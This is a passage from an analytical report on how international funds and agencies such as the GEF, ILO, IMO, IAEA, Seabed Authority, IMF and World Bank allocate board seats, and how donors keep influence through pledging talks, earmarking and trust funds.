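Funding did eventually shift away from the World Bank, but this took far longer than the change in votes. According to the GEF financial report, the Bank's share of GEF funding approvals fell from 57 per cent in the pilot to 8 per cent in the 2022–2026 round. UNDP's share fell from 40 to 30 per cent, while the UN Environment Programme's rose from 3 to 17 per cent. Fifteen other agencies now have 46 per cent. Recipients' power on the Council may have helped, but their seats alone cannot explain a change that came so late. The growing number of agencies competing for the work may also have contributed.

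Donors have kept much of their influence because they set priorities before the Council does. Every four years, contributors meet, usually four times, to raise new money. According to a paper on the latest round (GEF 2025), they first negotiate what the GEF should do, then agree on a target for the total, and finally make their pledges. The Council approves the package afterwards.

A poor country has a vote on the Council without contributing, but it must pay to join the negotiations that help decide what the Council will be asked to approve. The minimum contribution for taking part in the latest negotiations was SDR 4.5 million, or about $6 million. Developing countries have paid to take part since the first round. Eight recipients joined that round, and seven of them (Brazil, China, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mexico, Pakistan and Turkey) pledged exactly SDR 4 million each, which looks very much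 like the minimum at the time. India pledged SDR 6 million.

The Council can reject the package, but Marcoux and colleagues think this is very unlikely because members would fear losing the money. In the 2002–2003 talks, the United States, Britain and France wanted the GEF to rate countries on how well they could carry out projects and to allocate money accordingly. Most developing countries disliked the idea, and Germany and the Netherlands sided with them. The opponents had enough votes to block it, and the Council came close to holding its first ever vote, but the opponents gave way.

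Something similar happened in June 2026, when the Council endorsed a new funding round by consensus. Several members said they were disappointed that it was smaller than the last, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, but voting against it would not have produced a larger one. The GEF (2026) announced the result as a "final sprint to 2030".

These cases suggest that donors have a stronger veto than recipients, even when the two groups have equal votes. Recipients who block a decision hold up money they need, while donors who dislike a fund's direction can stop paying, which no voting rule prevents. The United States pledged $6 billion to the GCF over two rounds and paid $2 billion. In 2025 it cancelled the remaining $4 billion, which the developing countries' 12 board seats did not help them obtain, and in January 2026 it gave up its own seat.

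People who work with the GEF are nevertheless fairly content with how it runs. In a survey for the GEF Independent Evaluation Office's *Evaluation of the GEF Partnership and Governance Structure* (2018), 73 per cent agreed that the GEF was effectively governed and 77 per cent that the Council was appropriately diverse. Answers did not differ significantly between groups such as GEF staff and government officials. However, only 82 people answered these questions, and two-thirds of those invited did not respond to the survey. A board can also be diverse without being influential. In interviews for the evaluation, officials from the environmental treaties that the GEF serves said that donors had more say than they did in the fundraising talks.

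Recipients may also lose influence inside their own constituencies. In an earlier governance review, the GEF Independent Evaluation Office urged the fund to fix problems in the constituencies so that members would feel more ownership of the fund. A country that shares a Council member with ten others may well not learn what the Council decided until after the meeting.

Still, the recipients' seats are worth having. They seem most useful for blocking proposals, such as new conditions on grants or a rule that would make emerging economies pay. They are much less useful for raising more money, and they do not guarantee that the poorest recipients will benefit, since the countries in the bloc want different things. The GEF's new programme aims to direct 35 per cent of its resources to the least developed countries and small island states. That target came out of the contributors' negotiations,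 so donors are sometimes better allies for the poorest countries than larger developing countries are.

### Do recipient majorities put donors off?

The two funds where developing countries have a majority, the Adaptation Fund and the loss and damage fund, have raised the least money. The Global Fund's latest pledges come to about $3.8 billion a year, the GCF's to $2.5 billion and the GEF's to $1 billion. The Adaptation Fund seeks $300 million a year and received about $135 million in pledges at the 2025 climate summit. The loss and damage fund has received less than $800 million in pledges since it was created.

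This fits the creditors' argument at the IMF that governments will not pay for what they do not control. But both funds had other problems. The founders of the Adaptation Fund meant it to rely on a 2 per cent levy on carbon credits from projects in developing countries rather than on donations. The price of those credits fell from over €10 in 2011 to under €1 by 2013, and the fund had to start asking governments for money just as the much larger GCF was doing the same. In 2021, with the same board, it raised a record $356 million.

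Rich countries objected to the purpose of the loss and damage fund. They had resisted the idea for decades because they feared that paying for climate damage would amount to admitting legal liability for it. The agreement that set up the fund makes all payments voluntary, and the United States initially offered only $17.5 million. It probably would not have offered much more if developing countries had held two fewer seats.

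Cause and effect may also run the other way. Governments that expect to contribute little to a fund have less reason to fight over its board, so they may concede a majority to recipients.

Comparisons among the other funds give the creditors' argument little support. The GEF protects its donors best, since it is the only one of the six that gives votes for contributions, but it raises less than the GCF or the Global Fund. Donors provided about $1 billion for the GEF's pilot, which they controlled. After giving recipients a veto, they set a target of $2 billion for the next three years. The veto did not cause the increase, since the 1992 Earth Summit had by then made the environment a more popular cause, but it evidently did not deter donors either.

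Changes in donors' budgets seem to affect contributions more than the design of the board does. The GEF's latest round is 26 per cent smaller than the one before, and the pledges announced for the Global Fund fell by 28 per cent between 2022 and 2025, though neither fund had changed the balance of its board. GEF members have responded by setting up a working group on the fund's structure, oversight and donor base, which could reopen the question of who pays and how seats are divided. The loss and damage fund plans its first full fundraising round for 2027, which will show whether donors are willing to give large sums to a fund where they are in the minority.

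## Seats for states judged most important in a field

Several UN agencies reserve board seats for the states that matter most in the agency's field, such as shipping or nuclear power. A state qualifies by what it has or does in that field, and does not have to pay more than its ordinary dues. The Peacebuilding Commission similarly reserves seats for states that provide troops.

In practice, many of these seats go to states that would also win donor seats, because large economies tend to have the most factories, airlines and reactors. Six of the ten states with permanent seats on the board of the International Labour Organization (ILO) were also among the ten largest donors to the UN system in 2019–2021. The same was true of seven of the ten states in the top category at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), and five of the ten at the International Maritime Organization (IMO),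 which regulates shipping. Developing countries (those below the World Bank's high-income line) have three of the ten seats at the ILO and two of the ten at each of the others, slightly more than their share of the top ten donors, where China was the only one.

Governments can argue that these seats help the body do its work, which is harder to argue for donor seats. A rule on ship safety achieves little if the states that register most of the world's ships refuse to apply it, so governments have good reason to involve those states in writing it. But this argument works only if the seats go to states that are actually important, which depends on how importance is defined and who judges it.

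| Body | Board | Seats for importance | What counts | Who decides | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 56, including 28 governments | 10 | "Chief industrial importance", undefined | The board, with expert advice | No timetable |
| ICAO | 36 | About 10 | "Chief importance in air transport", undefined | Assembly | Every three years |
| IMO | 40 | 10 for shipping, 10 for trade | Interest in providing shipping services or in seaborne trade | Assembly | Every two years |
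| International Atomic Energy Agency | 35 | 13 | Most advanced nuclear technology, with regional balancing | The outgoing board | Every year |
| International Seabed Authority | 36 | 12, plus 6 for developing countries with special interests | Consumption, investment and exports | Assembly, from groups' nominees | Half the council every two years |

### The ILO's permanent seats

The ILO's governing body has 28 members from governments, 14 from employers and 14 from trade unions, according to ABC Color's *Empleadores y sindicatos piden a director reelecto de OIT ayudarles a capear* (2026). Ten governments hold permanent seats: Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Russia, Britain and the United States. The other 177 member states compete for the remaining 18 government seats every three years. Each of the 56 members has one vote and none has a veto, so the ten permanent members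 have no more voting power than the others.

The ILO's governing body decides which states are most important industrially, and the constitution does not define how to measure this. The governing body must first consult an impartial committee, and a state can appeal the decision to the full conference. India protested when the founders left it off the first list, and gained a seat in 1922, while still under British rule.

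The same ten states have held the seats for decades. In spring 2026 the governing body agreed to redraw the list with advice from a committee of experts, and scheduled the decision for November, according to the ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026). The ten states can vote on whether they still rank among the most important.

A state can keep one of these seats without paying its dues. The United States has refused to pay and owes about €280 million, or 70 per cent of all arrears, ABC Color reports. The ILO can suspend the vote of a member that falls two full years behind, but the member keeps its seat. The Rio Times' *UN Labour Body Re-Elects Togo's Houngbo* (2026) reports that 51 members of the governing body voted to re-elect the director-general in November 2026 and five abstained. Those 56 members fill every seat, so the United States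 had apparently kept its vote too.

### Forty years of trying to abolish them

In 1986 the ILO's conference adopted an amendment that would end the permanent seats. It would double the governing body to 112 members, 56 of them governments, and fill every government seat by election. Africa, the Americas, Asia and Europe would share nearly all the government seats, with 12 to 15 each depending on the region's population, economic activity and number of states.

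To take effect, the amendment needs ratification by two-thirds of the members, including at least five of the ten with permanent seats. Benin ratified it in December 1986 and Bangladesh in May 1987, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *Instrument for the amendment of the Constitution of the International Labour Organisation*). By 2026 at least 125 of the ILO's 187 members had ratified it, enough to meet the two-thirds condition. But too few of the ten have done so. In the early 2020s only India and Italy had, three short of the required five.

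The other eight can therefore keep their seats by doing nothing, much as the United States can keep its IMF veto by refusing to amend the rules. India probably risked little by ratifying, since it could expect to win an election in Asia. The new list of important states might help the amendment, because replacing a state that has not ratified with one that has would bring the total closer to five.

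### Elections at the aviation and shipping agencies

ICAO's assembly elects its council in three stages: first states of chief importance in air transport, then those that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and finally others chosen so that every region is represented. The founding treaty does not define "chief importance", so each government judges the candidates in a secret ballot. The United Arab Emirates, home to one of the world's largest international airlines, has sat on the council through the regional category. Russia lost its seat in the first category in 2022, after invading Ukraine, and failed to regain it in 2025.

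The IMO's council also has three categories of seats. Ten seats go to the states with the largest interest in providing international shipping services, and ten to those with the largest interest in seaborne trade, according to the IMO (2025). Another 20 go to states with other special interests in shipping, with all major regions represented.

The treaty's wording leaves unclear whether a ship counts for the country where it is registered or the country of its owner. IMO members argued over a similar question in 1959, when they elected a safety committee that was supposed to include the eight largest ship-owning nations. They left out Liberia and Panama, which ranked third and eighth by registered tonnage, because foreigners owned most of the ships registered there. The International Court of Justice advised in 1960 that registered tonnage was the right measure for that committee. But the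 wording for the council is looser, and the United States has a seat in the top category although few of the world's merchant ships fly its flag.

### How Liberia reached the top category

Liberia, one of the least developed countries, shows that a poor state can win a seat for importance in a field. It dropped out of the IMO's top category in 1995 and failed to return in 2007 and 2009, according to The New Dawn's *Liberia wins top post at IMO*. It won one of the 20 lesser seats in 2011 but lost it in 2019. Other governments told Liberia it belonged in the top category, so it ran for that category again and won in December 2023 with 132 votes. It kept the seat in November 2025 with 141 votes, according to MICAT, Liberia's information ministry.

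Liberia had a strong claim because its registry held about 5,000 vessels in 2023, or 14 per cent of the world's oceangoing fleet, according to The Inquirer (2023). The Maritime Executive's *Russia Voted Off of IMO Council* describes it as the largest registry by tonnage. But Liberia had repeatedly lost earlier elections when its fleet was also among the largest. The difference in 2023 was that many governments wanted to remove Russia, and Liberia was the only other challenger for the ten seats. Russia stood again in 2025, and the British government said it had lobbied other members to keep Russia out, according to Marine Link's *2026-2027 IMO Council Elected* (2025).

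The seat probably gives Liberia more influence than a donor ranking could. It is less clear how far the seat serves ordinary Liberians, because foreign companies own most of the ships and a company based in the US state of Virginia runs the registry.

### Regional balancing at the atomic energy agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the model for many proposals for an international AI agency, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Its outgoing board designates 13 of the next board's 35 members each year. It first picks the ten states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy including the production of source materials", such as uranium. It then adds the most advanced state from each of the agency's eight regions not represented among the ten. The assembly elects the other 22 members by region, for two years.

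Edwards points out that this partly corrects the geographical imbalance that technical seats create, whereas nothing similar offsets the permanent seats on the UN Security Council. Africa, for example, has a designated seat, usually held by South Africa, even if none of its states is among the world's ten most advanced.

The board has not always judged states on technical grounds. In 1977 it gave South Africa's seat to Egypt, which had a smaller nuclear industry, because most members objected to apartheid. It also never designated Kazakhstan, the largest uranium producer, during that country's first three decades as a member.

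Kazakhstan's importance even helped keep it out of the regional groups until 2025. A state needs a group's consent to join, and Edwards explains that the groups were wary of admitting such a strong rival for their seats. Bangladesh, which has been building a nuclear power station, still does not belong to a group. In 1999 the assembly approved an amendment that would place every state in a group, but it has never taken effect.

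### The Seabed Authority's council

The International Seabed Authority's rules apply to the ocean floor beyond national waters, where companies hope to mine metals such as nickel and cobalt. The rules for its council come from a 1994 agreement that rewrote part of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea to win over rich countries that had refused to join. The agreement, reproduced in the NUS Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (1994), prevails wherever it conflicts with that part of the convention.

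The next table combines election results from two International Seabed Authority documents, *Election to fill vacancies in the Council* (2026) and *Decision of the Assembly of the ISA regarding to the election* (2026).

| Group | Who qualifies | Seats | Members from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: consumers | States with over 2% of world consumption or imports of the minerals | 4 | China, Italy, Japan, Russia |
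| B: investors | States from among the eight largest investors in seabed mining | 4 | France, Germany, India, South Korea |
| C: exporters | Major exporters of the same minerals from land, including at least two developing countries | 4 | Australia, Canada, Chile, South Africa |
| D: special interests | Developing countries that are, for example, populous, landlocked, islands or among the least developed | 6 | Bangladesh, Brazil, Jamaica, Nauru, Uganda, Zimbabwe |
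| E: regions | States that balance the council geographically | 18 | 14 from Africa, Asia-Pacific and Latin America; 4 from Europe |

Members serve four years, though some agree to hand over their seat for part of the term, as Italy will to Norway for 2027. Before each election the Authority lists the states that meet the criteria. A state that qualifies for several groups can represent only one. Each of the first four groups nominates its own members. The percentages and rankings leave less room for political judgement than "chief importance" does.

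The council tries to reach consensus. If it fails, most decisions need two-thirds of the members voting, and a majority in any one of four "chambers" can block them. According to the treaty text on ChanRobles Virtual Law Library, groups A, B and C are each a chamber, and the developing countries in groups D and E together form the fourth, so it is not limited to those with special interests. From January 2027 the fourth chamber will have 20 members if every African, Asia-Pacific and Latin American state in the two groups counts as developing. It would then take 11 developing countries to block a decision, but only three states in group A, B or C.

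Three members can defeat a proposal that the other 33 support, but only if the three are a majority of a chamber. Australia, Canada and Chile could do this because they are a majority of the exporters, while Canada, India and Jamaica could not.

According to UNCLOS Debate, the US government under Richard Nixon outlined this approach in 1970 as a way to protect minorities while keeping one vote for each state. The approach gives no extra weight to a state's contributions, so an exporter that pays very little to the Authority has the same vote in its chamber as one that pays a great deal.

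Two important kinds of decision follow different rules. Mining regulations need consensus, as do measures to protect developing countries that would lose export income, so a single council member can block either. Once the Authority's technical commission recommends a mining contract, the council approves it unless two-thirds of the members, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. The chambers can therefore protect miners as well as the states that mining would harm, since two of the four investors could save a contract that the other 34 members wanted to reject.

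Large contributors also have power through the finance committee. The 1994 agreement guarantees the five largest contributors to the administrative budget a seat on it for as long as the Authority depends on members' dues. The committee decides matters of substance by consensus, and the council may make decisions that affect the budget only on the basis of the committee's recommendations. Many of the Authority's decisions require one organ to propose and another to decide, an arrangement that the 1994 agreement strengthened (Wolfrum 1995). A contributor on the finance committee can therefore hold up spending before the chambers vote on it.

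Still, the council protects states that could lose from its decisions much more than the other boards in this section do. Those states do not all agree, however. Nauru, a Pacific island state with one of the special-interest seats, has sponsored a company that wants to mine the seabed, while other Pacific states have called for a pause.

The council also reserves a seat in group A for the United States, which has never joined the Authority. The 1994 agreement lets the country that had the world's largest economy that year take a seat if it becomes a member, and Italy has agreed to give up its seat to make room. But since April 2025 the US government has moved to license mining in international waters itself. At their meetings in July 2026, members of the Authority reaffirmed its exclusive right to regulate such mining and discussed whether to seek a legal opinion on mining outside the convention,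 according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

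## What a seat changes for a developing country

Developing countries hold reserved seats on bodies such as the Seabed Authority's council. Researchers studying what a country gains from a seat on an international body have mostly looked for extra aid and loans, because money is easier to count than influence. Their main difficulty is that governments do not get seats at random. A country that is becoming more important may win a seat and attract more loans for the same reason, so simply comparing members with non-members could overstate the seat's effect.

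### Security Council seats and American aid

The ten elected members of the UN Security Council serve two-year terms and cannot stand again immediately. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) compared the US economic and military aid that developing countries received during their terms with what the same countries received in other years between 1946 and 2001, after allowing for worldwide and regional trends. Aid rose by 59 per cent on average during a term. For a country receiving the average amount of $26 million a year in 1996 prices, that would be about $16 million more.

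The estimate is imprecise, and by the usual statistical standard the data are consistent with anything from no effect to an increase of about 150 per cent. Comparing a country with itself over time accounts only for lasting differences between countries, such as Brazil's size. A country might still win a seat just as its influence is growing, and that influence, rather than the seat, could explain the increase.

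Kuziemko and Werker therefore ran two further tests. They first ranked years by how many New York Times articles mentioned the Security Council. Governments start campaigning for a seat years in advance, so they cannot arrange to serve during a crisis. Aid to members rose by nearly 170 per cent in the third of years with the most coverage, and did not rise in the third with the least.

The second test follows aid before, during and after a term. The percentages in the table are converted from the published estimates.

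| Year | US aid compared with the country's usual level |
|---|---|
| Year before election | −4% |
| Year of election | +52% |
| First year on the council | +55% |
| Second year on the council | +104% |
| First year after leaving | +22% |
| Second year after leaving | +16% |

Although the estimated effect on aid is clearly different from zero only in the second year on the council, the timing fits vote-buying better than two other explanations. If a country's growing influence explained the aid, aid should have started to rise before the election. If the seat had made donors more aware of the country's needs, the aid should have lasted longer.

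UN aid rose by only 8 per cent, an increase that could easily be due to chance, but it rose by 53 per cent in the busiest years. Most of the effect came from UNICEF, the UN children's fund, over which the United States has long had great influence.

A newer working paper, *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, examines how countries voted on the council between 1960 and 2015, not just whether they were members. It argues that the United States rewards friendly governments with its own aid and uses IMF loans to reward those that American voters distrust. This makes vote-buying a more convincing explanation, since a reward for membership alone would not depend on how a country voted.

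The amount of this aid depends on how much a powerful state wants the member's vote. The member gets money for supporting another state's decision and may lose money if it refuses. Yemen lost money after it declined to back the use of force against Iraq. Most boards never decide on anything like a war, so the lack of any effect in quiet years is probably the better guide to how much aid their seats bring.

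### World Bank directors and loans to their own countries

A seat on a lender's board gives a country more direct access to money. In *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance*, Kaja and Werker (2010) found that developing countries on the World Bank's board received more than twice as much from its main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), as those off the board. The average difference was $60 million. It grew when many countries wanted loans, especially for holders of the most influential seats. Kaja and Werker attributed the difference mainly to informal habits in the boardroom, because votes seemed to matter less. Since the money is lent, it is worth much less to a country than a $60 million grant.

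Kaja and Werker found that a board seat had no significant effect at IDA, the bank's fund for the poorest countries. Board members got more from IDA than other countries until 1989, but not since. Over that period, IDA came to rely more on a formula that uses staff ratings of each country's policies, and holding a seat does not appear to improve a country's rating. The end of the Cold War changed the bank's work at about the same time, so the formula may not be the whole explanation. A formula still helps the many poor countries without a director of their own, because they lose less by not having one.

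The bank's private-sector arm, the International Finance Corporation (IFC), lends to companies. *The Political Economy of International Finance Corporation Lending* (Dreher, Lang and Richert, 2017) uses data on more than 3,000 IFC projects from 1995 to 2015. A seat raised a country's chance of receiving a loan by about a fifth. The chance was not significantly higher just before or after the term, so a long-term rise in the country's importance is a less likely cause. But some of these loans do little for poor people, such as one that helped renovate a five-star hotel in Ghana owned by a Saudi prince's company.

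### A fairer test from the IMF's rotating seats

In *Does being an IMF executive board member (Re)pay?*, Malan (2018) used data on 99 countries from 1984 to 2014 and linked a seat on the IMF's executive board to larger loans and larger repayments. In *Small State Influence at the IMF Executive Board*, Luongo (2025) doubts that such comparisons can separate the effect of the seat from the reasons a country obtained it. For example, a government that expects a crisis may try harder to get a seat and then borrow more.

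To address this, Luongo studied the two African constituencies between 1980 and 2019. Their members took turns in an order fixed well in advance, so a government could not easily time its turn to suit its needs. Fast-growing countries with weaker administrations were somewhat more likely to get a turn, but the time since a country's last turn predicted its next one far better than its debt or the aid it received from large powers did. Of the studies described here, this one comes closest to a random assignment of seats.

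Countries with a director or deputy on the board had about four more loan conditions a year than they would have had without one. Luongo argues that governments want some of these conditions, even though they look like a disadvantage. Conditions on poverty or corruption can make a loan more popular at home, and conditions on wages and labour law can weaken the unions that organise protests. Both kinds increased, but those on poverty and corruption increased more.

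Conditions that the United States tends to favour, such as privatisation and freer trade, rose by about as much as the labour conditions. That estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but large states may still have imposed some of the extra conditions. So Luongo has good evidence that a seat changes a country's loan programme, but weaker evidence that governments wanted the change. Their citizens, particularly union members, may not have wanted it.

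### One director for 23 countries

Most African countries are represented on these boards only by a director they share with other countries. The next table shows how long each would wait for the director's job if the members of its group took turns, each serving one two-year term. The World Bank figures come from Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank Shareholding Review must deliver a better deal for African governments* (2025).

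| Board | Countries per African director | Years from one turn to the next |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, before the third African seat | 23 and 23 | 46 |
| IMF, since November 2024 | 14, 14 and 17 | 28 to 34 |
| World Bank, 2025 | 23, 22 and 3 | 46, 44 and 6 |

The World Bank's third African director represents only Nigeria, South Africa and Angola, so the extra seat did little to reduce the load on the other two directors. Dividing the 48 countries they represent evenly among the three would give each director 16. The article, by two staff members of the consultancy Development Reimagined, calls for groups of ten to twelve countries, which would take four or five directors.

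Waiting matters because a director's own country seems to get the most attention. Luongo finds that African directors spoke nearly twice as long at the IMF board when it discussed their own country. Edwin Mtei, a Tanzanian who represented a large African constituency, wrote in his memoirs that he could concentrate on his wider duties only once Tanzania's loan was settled. The other members can do little about a director who neglects them. Woodward (2007) notes in *IMF Voting Reform* that governments cannot dismiss a director they have elected, and that many directors consult their members only occasionally.

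Some poor states have given up their turn in exchange for aid. According to Luongo, several Central Asian countries receive Swiss aid in return for letting Switzerland hold the seat of their shared IMF constituency. A rich country can therefore pay for a seat even where the rules do not provide for it.

### Too much work and too little time

Directors' workloads vary widely. *Governance of the IMF* (Kim, de Las Casas and Abrams, 2018), a report by the fund's evaluation office, counts the lending programmes in each constituency from 2008 to 2017. Nine of the 24 constituencies had none. The busiest had 53, which lasted 1,309 months in total, an average of about eleven programmes at a time. Its director had to follow these as well as the policy papers that every director had to read.

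Directors from rich countries also get more help from home. Their finance ministries and central banks can analyse a proposal and send instructions, while directors from poorer countries often have to work out a position with their own small staff. According to Kim and colleagues, some therefore focus on certain items and deal with others superficially. At the World Bank, according to Bretton Woods Project, the staffing limit for each director's office does not rise with the number of countries the director represents.

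Directors also leave soon after they have learned the job. Their median time in office at the IMF fell from about 25 months in 2009–2013 to about 21 months in the years before 2018, partly because large constituencies changed directors more often. Staff usually stay much longer, so they know the rules and each other better than a new director can. Over 80 per cent of the directors and advisers who answered the evaluators' survey wanted a minimum term, most often three years, but fewer than a third of those invited replied. Longer terms would also make countries wait longer for the seat, and with three-year terms each country in a group of 23 would get one turn every 69 years.

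A small diplomatic mission faces a similar problem in New York, where the same few people may have to follow the Peacebuilding Commission, UN Women and the General Assembly, and some of the meetings will clash. Governments also need specialists for technical bodies. The Seabed Authority's meetings in July 2026 lasted nearly three weeks, a long time for a small government to spare its only expert on mining or marine law.

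### What the large donors settle beforehand

Even a well-prepared director may arrive after the important choices have been made. As early as the 1960s, IDA's five biggest contributors (France, Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States) met privately before decisions to discuss how much money the fund should raise. The contributors' talks at the Global Environment Facility serve a similar purpose today.

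At the IMF, the G7 and EU governments coordinate their positions more closely than developing countries do. Woodward calculated in 2007 that the eleven directors who met as a developing-country group had 30.4 per cent of the votes. To win a simple majority without any G7 country, they would have had to agree among themselves and persuade at least five of the six other non-G7 directors. Their interests often differed, and directors busy with loan programmes had little time to negotiate a common position.

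Developing countries have become somewhat better organised since then. Directors told Kim and colleagues that emerging economies had gained influence on the board, partly because the five original BRICS countries coordinated. But these are mostly large countries with their own directors, so the smallest borrowers may have gained little.

### Measures meant to help

Extra staff are the most direct remedy for an overloaded office. In 2003 the IMF gave each of its two African offices three more technical advisers. Four years later, Woodward thought it was unclear how far this had solved the problem. In 2014 the board moved money to offices representing many countries, enough for each to hire at most two more advisers. But most directors' offices consistently spent less than their budgets, according to Kim and colleagues. The busiest offices may still have been short of money, but they also had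 difficulty finding suitable people, because directors often have to choose from the candidates their member governments send.

The IMF has also let large constituencies appoint a second deputy director. Luongo found almost the same increase in conditions for countries whose national was the deputy as for those that held the director's post, so a second deputy might spread the benefits of a turn to more countries. The original rule covered only groups of more than 19 countries, in practice the two African ones. Members later lowered the threshold to seven, so Canada's group qualifies too.

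Training has had less success with directors, who cast the votes. The IMF expanded its introductory course in 2014, and many advisers attend, but few directors do.

Observer rights let a state or organisation follow a meeting without voting. If Luongo is right that deputies do as well as directors, access to staff and information may matter more than formal votes, so observer status could be worth having. But richer members can also benefit from it. The European Central Bank has observer status at the IMF board, and some directors described this to the evaluators as preferential treatment for Europe.

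A travel fund can get an official to the meeting, but someone still has to read the documents beforehand. A technical office shared by several governments can do that reading, though it helps much less when those governments disagree. Neither is likely to achieve much if the large donors have already settled the outcome.

### Attending, speaking and changing a decision

Attending without speaking can be worse than useless at the IMF, because the board normally treats a director's silence as agreement with the staff's recommendation. A director who stays silent for lack of time to prepare is therefore counted as supporting it.

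Leading a constituency helps a country get its views across. *Power By Proxy* (Arias and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52,551 internal IMF documents from 1987 to 2017 and found that states, even weak ones, promoted their views on climate change more effectively when they led their constituency. But this evidence covers what the board discussed, and a view can appear in the record without affecting a loan or a policy.

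The board approves nearly every programme that reaches it, so most of the influence on loans comes earlier. Luongo reports that a director took part in ten of 19 negotiations (53%) with African countries that had a national on the board, against 34 of 196 (17%) with those that did not. The records do not identify the directors, and 19 is a small number, but the large gap suggests that a seat helps partly by getting a country's representative into the earlier talks.

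Directors and staff disagree about how much the board's views count after that. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, three-quarters of the senior staff who replied said they took the board's comments into account at least to some extent. Half of the respondents from directors' offices thought staff acted on the board's decisions adequately but often late.

In survey experiments in Argentina, China, South Africa and Turkey, *Developing Country Representation and Public Attitudes Toward International Organizations* found that better representation of developing countries raised public support for taking part in the IMF, mainly because people saw the process as fairer. Large shareholders therefore have a reason to offer seats even when they do not intend to give up control.

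Luongo thinks the IMF runs on a bargain in which small states on the board get more say over their own loans and leave most other business to the large powers. If so, a seat can change a country's own programme without changing the rules for everyone else, and the other members of its constituency must wait their turn to hold the seat.

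## How donors use money outside the boardroom

The practical argument for donor seats is that without them, large contributors will give less or attach conditions that take decisions away from the board. Much of this has happened at the UN, where donors now decide how to use most development and humanitarian money before any board discusses it. But donors that already have seats or vetoes do the same.

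### Earmarking

Suppose a government has $10 million for UN Women. If it pays the money into the core budget, staff propose how to divide it among countries and programmes, and the board, where the donor has at most one vote, approves the plan. If it earmarks the money, it negotiates an agreement with staff. The agreement might name a project on domestic violence in Jordan and set a budget and reporting dates. Staff must then spend the whole sum on that project. The board can discuss UN Women's general strategy, but it does not choose the project.

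No single seat gives a donor that much control. Earmarking is therefore attractive even to governments with a place on the board.

Core contributions made up 12.7 per cent of voluntary money for the UN's development and humanitarian work in 2023, and that share has probably fallen since. *Cut to the Quick* (Hendra, 2026) reports that core contributions fell by 27 per cent in 2025, the largest drop on record, while a projection put the fall in total contributions at 12 per cent. UN Women has a higher core share than the average. In 2025 it received $141.1 million in core money and $382.1 million in earmarked money, so 27 per cent was core, according to the unaudited figures in its *Annex I* (2026).

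Ten countries give about three quarters of all voluntary contributions to the UN, according to The Global Observatory's *The UN’s Hidden Power Architecture* (2026), which draws on a study by the think tanks Cepei and IDOS. IDOS's *Power, Money, and Influence in the UN development system* (2026) reports that respondents to the study's survey rated the influence of traditional donors as high or very high 91 per cent of the time, against 27 per cent for the Global South. The survey measures perceptions, but they are consistent with the funding figures.

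Earmarking also changes how agencies behave. Helgason argues that they keep expanding their mandates to attract uncertain funding, so their work overlaps. The Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation (2026) reports that at an event in June 2026, the researcher Angela Heucher pointed to recent findings that earmarking weakens recipient countries' ownership of programmes.

Still, some earmarked money would never have reached an international body as core money. OECD's *Funding to the multilateral development system* reports that between 2010 and 2021, earmarked contributions rose from 11 to 17 per cent of the main donor countries' aid, while the aid they gave directly to other countries fell from 63 to 55 per cent. Core contributions stayed at around 27 per cent, so donors mostly earmarked money they would otherwise have given directly. Since then core contributions have dropped to 23 per cent, so earmarking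 may now be replacing them.

### How UN boards lost control of the money

Erin Graham's *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations* (2024) traces the origins of earmarking much further back than most accounts, which start in the 1990s. In the UN's early decades, governments funded two technical aid programmes, the Expanded Program on Technical Assistance and the Special Fund, through voluntary contributions. A donor could decide how much to give and could threaten to give less, but the rules prohibited earmarks, so the programmes' governing bodies still divided the money.

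The ban never fully stopped donors from restricting how their money was spent. The Soviet Union gave roubles that the UN could spend only on Soviet goods and services. In the 1960s the Netherlands, Sweden and others offered money for particular purposes, and in 1967 the UN Development Programme (UNDP), which had absorbed the two programmes, began to allow earmarks. These donors wanted to add to their core contributions so that the UN could do more. Decades later, other governments used the same rule to give earmarked money instead of core money. By 2021 donors were earmarking 61 per cent of the UN's $60 billion income.

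Graham thinks earmarking should change how people compare the UN with the World Bank and the IMF. Developing countries have equal votes on many UN boards, but those votes matter less when the board does not allocate the money. Rich countries that complain of being outvoted at the UN often earmark most of what they give.

The 1967 decision may not have been as pivotal as this account suggests. The UN's financial regulations of 1950 already provided for gifts for purposes the donor chose, so the ban at UNDP and its predecessors may have been an exception that would have ended anyway. Either way, the Dutch and the Swedes earmarked money to expand the UN's work, not because they lacked seats.

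### Votes and earmarks as substitutes

Graham and Serdaru (2020), in *Power, Control, and the Logic of Substitution in Institutional Design*, argue that donors restrict their money more when they have less formal control. They compared climate funds attached to development banks with climate funds in the UN system. Members of the banks generally accept that states with more money at stake should have more votes, but most UN members expect equal representation, so rich states would struggle to win weighted voting there.

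The funds attached to banks used weighted voting. At the UN funds, rich states sought rules that let them earmark their contributions. They could then control how a fund spent their money even where developing countries seemed to have equal influence on the board.

This comparison is the best support for the practical argument, but it concerns weighted votes, which can give large donors real control over a budget. The reserved seats at the Peacebuilding Commission and UN Women carry one vote each, so a donor that wants to decide where its money goes would give up a lot by accepting one in place of an earmark. The two groups of funds also differ in ways other than their voting rules, so the comparison cannot show how far any one donor would relax its conditions in return for more votes.

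Donors also change how they give when their votes stay the same. The OECD reports that by 2024 the United States had cut its core contributions to international bodies by $7.3 billion and raised its earmarked contributions by $9.4 billion, largely to support Ukraine. Germany did the reverse, adding $7.5 billion in core money and cutting $9.2 billion in earmarked money. The OECD attributes these shifts to domestic politics, budget procedures and different views of what international bodies are for. No change in the two countries' seats or votes could explain such large shifts in opposite directions.

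### Trust funds with their own committees

A trust fund takes earmarking further by having its own committee decide how the money is spent. One or more donors sign an agreement with an agency or bank, which keeps their money in a separate account. The committee, which usually includes donors, chooses which projects to support. The agency or bank's main board may approve the arrangement at the start, but it does not choose the projects.

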